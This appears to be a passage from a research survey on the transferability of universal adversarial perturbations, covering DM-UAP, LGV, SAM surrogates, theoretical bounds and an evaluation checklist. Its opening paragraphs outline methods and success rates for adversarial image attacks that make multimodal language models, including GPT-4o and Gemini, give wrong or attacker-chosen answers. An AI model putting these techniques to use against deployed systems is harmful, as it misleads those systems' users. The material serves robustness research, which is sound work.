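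*LAMP* learns two perturbations on one surrogate model, Mantis-CLIP, keeping its image encoder and language model frozen, and adds them to some of the images in a prompt. Over seven models and five benchmarks, its average success rate is 75.8%, compared with 56.3% for the best earlier attack. The success rate is the share of attacked prompts that get a wrong answer, so, as with the purification results, it can include mistakes the model would make without an attack. The attack appears to do better on Qwen-VL-Chat, which was not used to learn the perturbations (79.9%), than on its own surrogate (71.9%), and the earlier attacks show the same pattern. The most likely reason is that Qwen-VL-Chat makes more mistakes on these benchmarks without any attack. The 19.5-point gain over the best earlier attack is more informative than either success rate, because both methods are tested on the same models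 and questions.

In *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) take on the harder task of making a commercial model describe any image as one chosen target. They get variety from several image encoders with fixed weights and from random crops of the source and target images. With perturbations limited to 16/255, their attack beat the best earlier universal method on unseen images by 23.7 points on GPT-4o and 19.9 points on Gemini 2.0.

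Their crops make successive gradients disagree, much as DM-UAP does by moving the weights. To reduce this, they average the gradient over m views of the target at each step, which divides the variance due to the choice of view by m. They also start from a perturbation learned on many other targets, and 50 steps from there do at least as well as 300 from zero. As with DM-UAP, comparing by number of steps leaves out some of the computation, here the training that produced the starting perturbation. That training adds little computation per target if the attacker reuses the starting perturbation for many targets.

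### A checklist for a new result

1. Separate the white-box results from the transfer results, and recompute the average without closely related pairs such as VGG16 and VGG19.
2. Look at the gain for each surrogate. If one network supplies most of it, check whether the baseline worked properly there.
3. Count the updates of δ and the gradients behind each one, for every method and every number of training images.
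4. Check that the methods share a loss, a labelling rule and an equally good optimiser. For a min-max method, the baseline should include SGA with momentum.
5. Find out who tuned the baseline, and for which networks. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026), which attacks systems that detect network intrusions, sets a useful example by comparing methods both at a fixed step size and at a step size tuned for each.
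6. Look for an ablation that removes only the new component, and ask whether the version without it got the same amount of computation.
7. Ask for the spread over several runs, with a new sample of training images each time.
8. For any defence that alters the input, ask for the same measurement on clean images.
9. Ask for accuracy before and after the attack as well as the fooling ratio.

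## Whether moving one model's weights helps against other models

DM-UAP trains δ on slightly altered copies of one model, but in the transfer setting δ must fool models that someone else trained, often with a different architecture. Zhang and colleagues argue that the copies can substitute for those models. They reason that more variation, even within one architecture, pushes δ towards weaknesses that many models share and away from those specific to one set of weights. DM-UAP's higher transfer scores fit this claim, but Adam or the extra computation could also have produced them. Two theoretical bounds and experiments on related attacks give a better idea of when altered copies help.

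### A bound based on the distance between weights

Jin and colleagues compare the average loss that δ causes in two situations: on the surrogate with the images used to compute δ, and on the target with unseen images. The difference is the transferability gap. Write τ_W for the gap when surrogate and target are the same model, and τ_B when their weights differ. Then

0 ≤ τ_B − τ_W ≤ C · W₁(θ̂, θ)

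Here θ̂ is the surrogate's weights and θ is the target's. The Lipschitz constant C limits how fast the loss can change as the weights change. If C = 2, moving the weights by a distance of 0.1 changes the loss by at most 0.2.

Training involves random choices, so Jin and colleagues treat both sets of weights as random. The 1-Wasserstein distance, W₁, is the smallest average distance the surrogate's possible weights would have to move to match the distribution of the target's. For two specific networks, W₁ is ‖θ̂ − θ‖, and the upper bound holds because replacing θ̂ with θ changes the loss on every image by at most C‖θ̂ − θ‖, so it can widen the gap by at most that amount.

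With random weights, the bound can fail. Attacks lose much of their strength between two networks trained separately with the same recipe, because δ depends on the particular surrogate. But both networks come from the same distribution, so W₁ is zero and the bound allows no extra gap. The inequality can hold in general only if each surrogate is paired with a nearby target, which an attacker cannot arrange.

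The distance can also be large when transfer is perfect. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the weights but leaves every prediction the same. The bound still holds in that case, but it gives almost no information about transfer.

Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the target's architecture. Without that assumption, the distance between the two models' weights has no meaning. For example, VGG16 has more than twice as many weights as ResNet152, so one can't subtract one list from the other. The bound therefore doesn't cover transfer between any two of the five networks in DM-UAP's main test, since they all have different architectures.

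Even within one architecture, the bound gives no reason to prefer DM-UAP to SPGD. Its right-hand side contains the two models and the constant C, but not δ, so it has the same value for every attack. To argue for DM-UAP, one would have to show that training on moved weights makes the loss under the resulting δ less sensitive to changes in the model.

### A bound based on flatness and diverse surrogates

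Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, give a bound that does depend on the attack. They study adversarial examples for single images and use a loss that is low when the attack succeeds. In outline, their result is

expected loss on the targets ≤ average loss on the surrogates + sharpness + model discrepancy

The sharpness term is small if the attack still works after slight changes to the attacked image. The discrepancy term measures how differently the surrogate and target distributions respond to adversarial examples. An attack with low loss on the surrogates can therefore still fail on the targets if either term is large.

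To compare different architectures, Zheng and colleagues assume that one large function, with a single space of weights, can represent them all. One could build such a function by placing a VGG and a ResNet side by side and adding a switch that selects one. The two networks' weight distributions would share no weights, so standard measures of the difference between distributions would be at their maximum. But the discrepancy in the bound includes only differences that matter for the attack, so it can still be small if both networks respond similarly.

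The theory treats the surrogates as a sample of models, and the size of that sample matters. Zheng and colleagues draw on the PAC-Bayes theorem, a standard result on generalization, which adds a penalty of

√((KL + ln(n/p)) / (2(n − 1)))

Here n is the number of sampled models, p is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails, and KL measures how far the chosen solution is from a distribution fixed in advance. With p = 0.05 and KL = 0, the penalty is 0.54 for ten models and 0.20 for 100, on a loss between 0 and 1. With one model the denominator is zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

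If DM-UAP's 1,600 moved models counted as independent draws, the penalty would fall to 0.06. But they all come from a small neighbourhood of one surrogate, so the guarantee would cover only that neighbourhood, and the discrepancy between the neighbourhood and the target would remain. The bound's sharpness term also concerns changes to the image, so the bound supports RAP more directly than it supports moving the weights.

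Zheng and colleagues use their bound to derive an attack that extends RAP. It selects several surrogates with different vulnerabilities and computes a separate reverse perturbation for each. In tests on ImageNet-style photographs and CIFAR-10, it transferred better than 23 existing attacks, and both the flatness and the diversity of the surrogates contributed. The surrogates were different models, so the results don't show whether altered copies of a single model provide useful diversity.

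### Collecting weights from a wide neighbourhood

The best evidence that moving one model's weights can help against other models comes from *LGV*. Its single-image attack, also called LGV, first continues training a finished ResNet-50 for ten epochs at a constant learning rate of 0.05, half the rate at which ordinary training began. This high rate moves the weights out of the region where training had settled. The method saves the weights four times per epoch, which gives 40 models about 1,250 training steps apart. Each of the attack's 50 steps then uses the gradient from one saved model, cycling through the 40 in random order.

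The tests used 2,000 ImageNet images that all eight target networks classify correctly, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table gives the share of those images that each target misclassified under attack.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | VGG19 | Inception-v3 | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet-50 | 45.3% | 29.6% | 16.6% | 5.3% | 23.1% |
| Original, moved at random at each step | 60.6% | 40.5% | 22.7% | 6.6% | 31.4% |
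| Average of the 40 saved sets of weights | 84.9% | 63.9% | 42.4% | 12.2% | 50.3% |
| That average, moved at random at each step | 90.2% | 71.7% | 47.4% | 13.5% | 55.8% |
| The 40 saved models in turn (LGV) | 95.4% | 85.5% | 67.8% | 25.3% | 70.9% |

The target ResNet-50 was trained separately, so the results in its column also measure transfer. Every attack in the table uses one gradient per step, so a longer attack can't explain the improvement. LGV quadrupled the success rate on VGG19, even though every saved model was a ResNet-50. Variants of one architecture can evidently help a lot against another, at least for single-image attacks.

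The second row is the random-weight control that DM-UAP lacks. Randomly moving the weights raised the success rate by 15.3 points on ResNet-50 and by 1.3 points on Inception-v3, where the original rate was very low. Relative to the original rates, the gains on all eight targets were between 25% and 41%, so random moves helped about as much across architectures as within one. They did so only within a narrow range of noise levels.

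That gain depended on changing the weights from step to step. When the whole attack used one randomly moved copy, none of the ten directions tested improved transfer. Used individually, the 40 saved models were also generally weaker surrogates than the original network.

Yet the third row shows that one fixed model can also bring a large gain. Averaging the saved weights gives a model in a much flatter region of the loss. The largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, which measures the greatest curvature, is 30, compared with 558 for the original network. The individual saved models are in between, at 168, but they don't transfer better than the original, so a flatter loss doesn't guarantee better transfer.

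The direction of the weight changes also matters. LGV beat random moves around the averaged model by 15 points on average. In another test, the researchers ran LGV on a second, independently trained ResNet-50 and added its deviations to the first network's averaged weights. These deviations beat random ones by 8.6 points on average, so separate networks share some useful directions. When added to an ordinary network, the deviations worked best at half size. At full size they moved the weights out of the region of low loss, and the success rate was 32.8 points lower on average.

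### Training a flatter surrogate

Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, train a flatter surrogate and keep its weights fixed during the attack. They use sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which works much like adversarial weight perturbation but on unmodified images. For each update, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so training favours weights around which the loss stays low. ρ is usually 0.05, but Gubri and colleagues found that 0.3 gave the best transfer. The table shows average success rates on ten targets per dataset, with ResNet-50 surrogates and a budget of 4/255.

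| How the surrogate was trained | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training to the end | 17.8% | 56.1% |
| Ordinary training, stopped early | 20.0% | 70.2% |
| Average of weights from the last quarter of training | 20.8% | 60.3% |
| SAM with ρ = 0.3 | 48.8% | 85.5% |

Training with SAM at the larger radius makes a model a better surrogate for attacks but a less accurate classifier. On ImageNet, a smaller network, ResNet-18, reached 69.8% accuracy with ordinary training, 70.3% with SAM at the usual radius and 67.9% at the larger one. A closer fit to the data therefore can't explain the gain in transfer.

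Gubri and colleagues also combined SAM with other attacks. Replacing the ordinary surrogate with one trained by SAM raised the ImageNet success rate of a simple momentum attack from 26.8% to 59.6%, but raised that of LGV only from 53.5% to 54.7%. They describe SAM and LGV as complementary, but the small gain for LGV suggests that the two methods mostly exploit the same property.

### How DM-UAP's moves compare

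| Method | How the weights move | How far |
|---|---|---|
| DM-UAP | Down the clean loss on one minibatch, then back to the start | At most 1 by default; tests went up to 16 |
| Random control in LGV | In a new random direction at each attack step | About 25 |
| LGV | Through ten epochs of training at a high learning rate | Far enough to leave the original region |
| SAM | Up the loss before every training update | 0.3 at each update |

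The SAM and DM-UAP radii aren't comparable as distances from a finished model, even though SAM's looks smaller. SAM applies its step throughout training and ends with a different network, whereas all of DM-UAP's moved models stay close to the surrogate it was given.

The direction in which DM-UAP moves the weights is a greater concern. Its weight step in effect continues the surrogate's training, and in Gubri and colleagues' experiments, training a surrogate for longer eventually reduced transfer. On CIFAR-10, the learning rate was first cut at epoch 50 of 150, and transfer peaked within five epochs of that cut. Transfer was much lower by the end of training, after the loss had fallen further and become sharper. LGV moves the weights the other way, and its saved models fit the data less well. Together they classify 70.8% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the original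 network.

Moving the weights could still help DM-UAP, because the variety among the moved models could help even if each one is a slightly worse surrogate. But the LGV and SAM results give no particular reason to prefer models that fit the clean images better.

### A test across ResNets and transformers

Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, tested perturbations from a min-max problem in which a CIFAR-10 classifier is trained against a second neural network that alters its images. The second network is trained to raise the classifier's loss, with a penalty on the squared distance it moves each image. It gives each image its own perturbation, so the test doesn't involve a single shared δ.

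The source model, R1, is a ResNet-18. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues altered 9,085 test images with the map trained against R1 and tested four other ResNet-18s and four vision transformers on the same altered images. Within each group, the models differ only in their training settings. In the table, "shared errors" is the share of the 2,336 altered images misclassified by R1 that the target model also misclassified. "Different wrong label" is the share of those shared errors on which the two models predicted different wrong labels.

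| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on altered images | Fall, in points | Shared errors | Different wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (source) | 92.38% | 74.29% | 18.09 | – | – |
| R2 | 98.14% | 42.34% | 55.80 | 90.75% | 42.78% |
| R3 | 91.54% | 50.99% | 40.55 | 87.46% | 36.76% |
| R4 | 89.99% | 46.35% | 43.64 | 86.86% | 42.34% |
| R5 | 91.71% | 52.45% | 39.26 | 82.49% | 47.85% |
| ViT1 | 89.37% | 49.39% | 39.98 | 81.46% | 56.96% |
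| ViT2 | 78.22% | 53.54% | 24.68 | 72.60% | 54.13% |
| ViT3 | 82.32% | 54.38% | 27.95 | 75.47% | 55.30% |
| ViT4 | 92.42% | 57.29% | 35.12 | 78.72% | 55.41% |

The perturbations transferred best to the other ResNets, whose accuracy fell by 44.8 points on average, compared with 31.9 for the transformers. But the two groups overlap, since ViT1 lost slightly more accuracy than R5. The averages also exaggerate the role of architecture, because ViT2 and ViT3 had low clean accuracy and therefore less to lose. ViT1 and ViT4, whose clean accuracy is close to that of most of the ResNets, lost 37.6 points on average.

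The wrong labels separate the groups more clearly. Every ResNet agreed with R1 on the wrong label more often than any transformer did, which suggests that the perturbations exploit some features specific to ResNets. The shared errors are harder to interpret because they include images that a model would misclassify even without a perturbation. R1 gets about 690 of the 9,085 unperturbed images wrong, and images that are hard for one network are often hard for others.

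All eight targets lost more accuracy than R1, probably because only R1 had trained against this attack. The experiment shows that perturbations from a min-max problem can transfer to a very different architecture, though they lose some strength. It did not compare them with perturbations computed on a fixed R1, so it can't show whether the min-max training improved transfer.

### Variety, flatness or better optimisation

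DM-UAP's transfer gains have at least three possible explanations. Its many moved models may provide variety, its δ may lie in a flatter region of the loss, or it may optimise δ better. The single-image experiments favour variety and flatness. Momentum, which improves only the optimiser, raised LGV's eight-target average from 23.1% to 28.3%, a much smaller gain than LGV's own. But variety can also come from changing the image instead of the weights. Randomly resizing the image at each step raised the same average to 47.1%, well above the 31.4% from random weight moves.

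A UAP might behave differently, since its gradient already averages over many images. Better optimisation also matters more for UAPs trained on 500 images, where SPGD often stops far short of a good solution.

One way to test the third explanation is to compare attacks that are equally strong on the surrogate. With 10,000 images, DM-UAP and SGA had almost the same white-box fooling ratio on AlexNet and on ResNet152, yet DM-UAP's transfer average was 4.4 points higher with AlexNet as the surrogate and 0.9 points higher with ResNet152. The AlexNet result suggests that DM-UAP does more than optimise δ further, but it isn't conclusive, because two perturbations can fool the same share of images even when one raises the loss much more.

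A direct experiment would compute δ against each of the following surrogates. Every version would use the same images, loss, optimiser and total number of gradients, with the image radius r set to zero.

| Surrogate | What the result would show |
|---|---|
| Original model, fixed | How far better optimisation goes on its own |
| One of DM-UAP's moved models, fixed | Whether a single moved model is a better surrogate |
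| A model trained with SAM, fixed | The effect of a flatter surrogate without variety |
| A random copy for each minibatch | The effect of variety without a chosen direction |
| A copy moved up the clean loss for each minibatch | Whether lowering the loss is what helps |
| DM-UAP's moved model for each minibatch | The effect of the full weight step |
| One of LGV's saved models for each minibatch | The effect of variety over a much wider region |

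The experimenter should save δ throughout each run and compare transfer at equal average loss on the original model. Better optimisation explains the differences if transfer is the same at equal loss, but not if the versions with changing weights transfer better. To check flatness, the experimenter could move the original model's weights at random by increasing distances and record how quickly the loss under each δ falls. Flatness would be enough to explain the differences if perturbations whose loss falls equally quickly also transferred equally well, however many models were used to produce them.

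The targets should include several separately trained copies of the surrogate's architecture, some close relatives and some unrelated networks, with results reported for each group. If moving the weights improves transfer only to the separate copies, the moved models are poor stand-ins for other architectures. In networks with batch normalization, moving the weights also shifts the internal values that these layers normalize, so the layers' statistics should be recomputed after each move, as *LGV* did using 10% of the training data. Without that step, a moved model may do badly because its statistics are out of date rather than because of its new weights.

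LGV's models can be reused for multiple perturbations. Collecting them takes ten epochs on ImageNet, or about 12.8 million per-image gradients, while DM-UAP's weight steps take 2 million for each δ computed from 10,000 images. If LGV's saved models worked as well for UAPs as for single images, collecting them would take fewer gradients than DM-UAP's weight steps for seven or more perturbations on the same surrogate.
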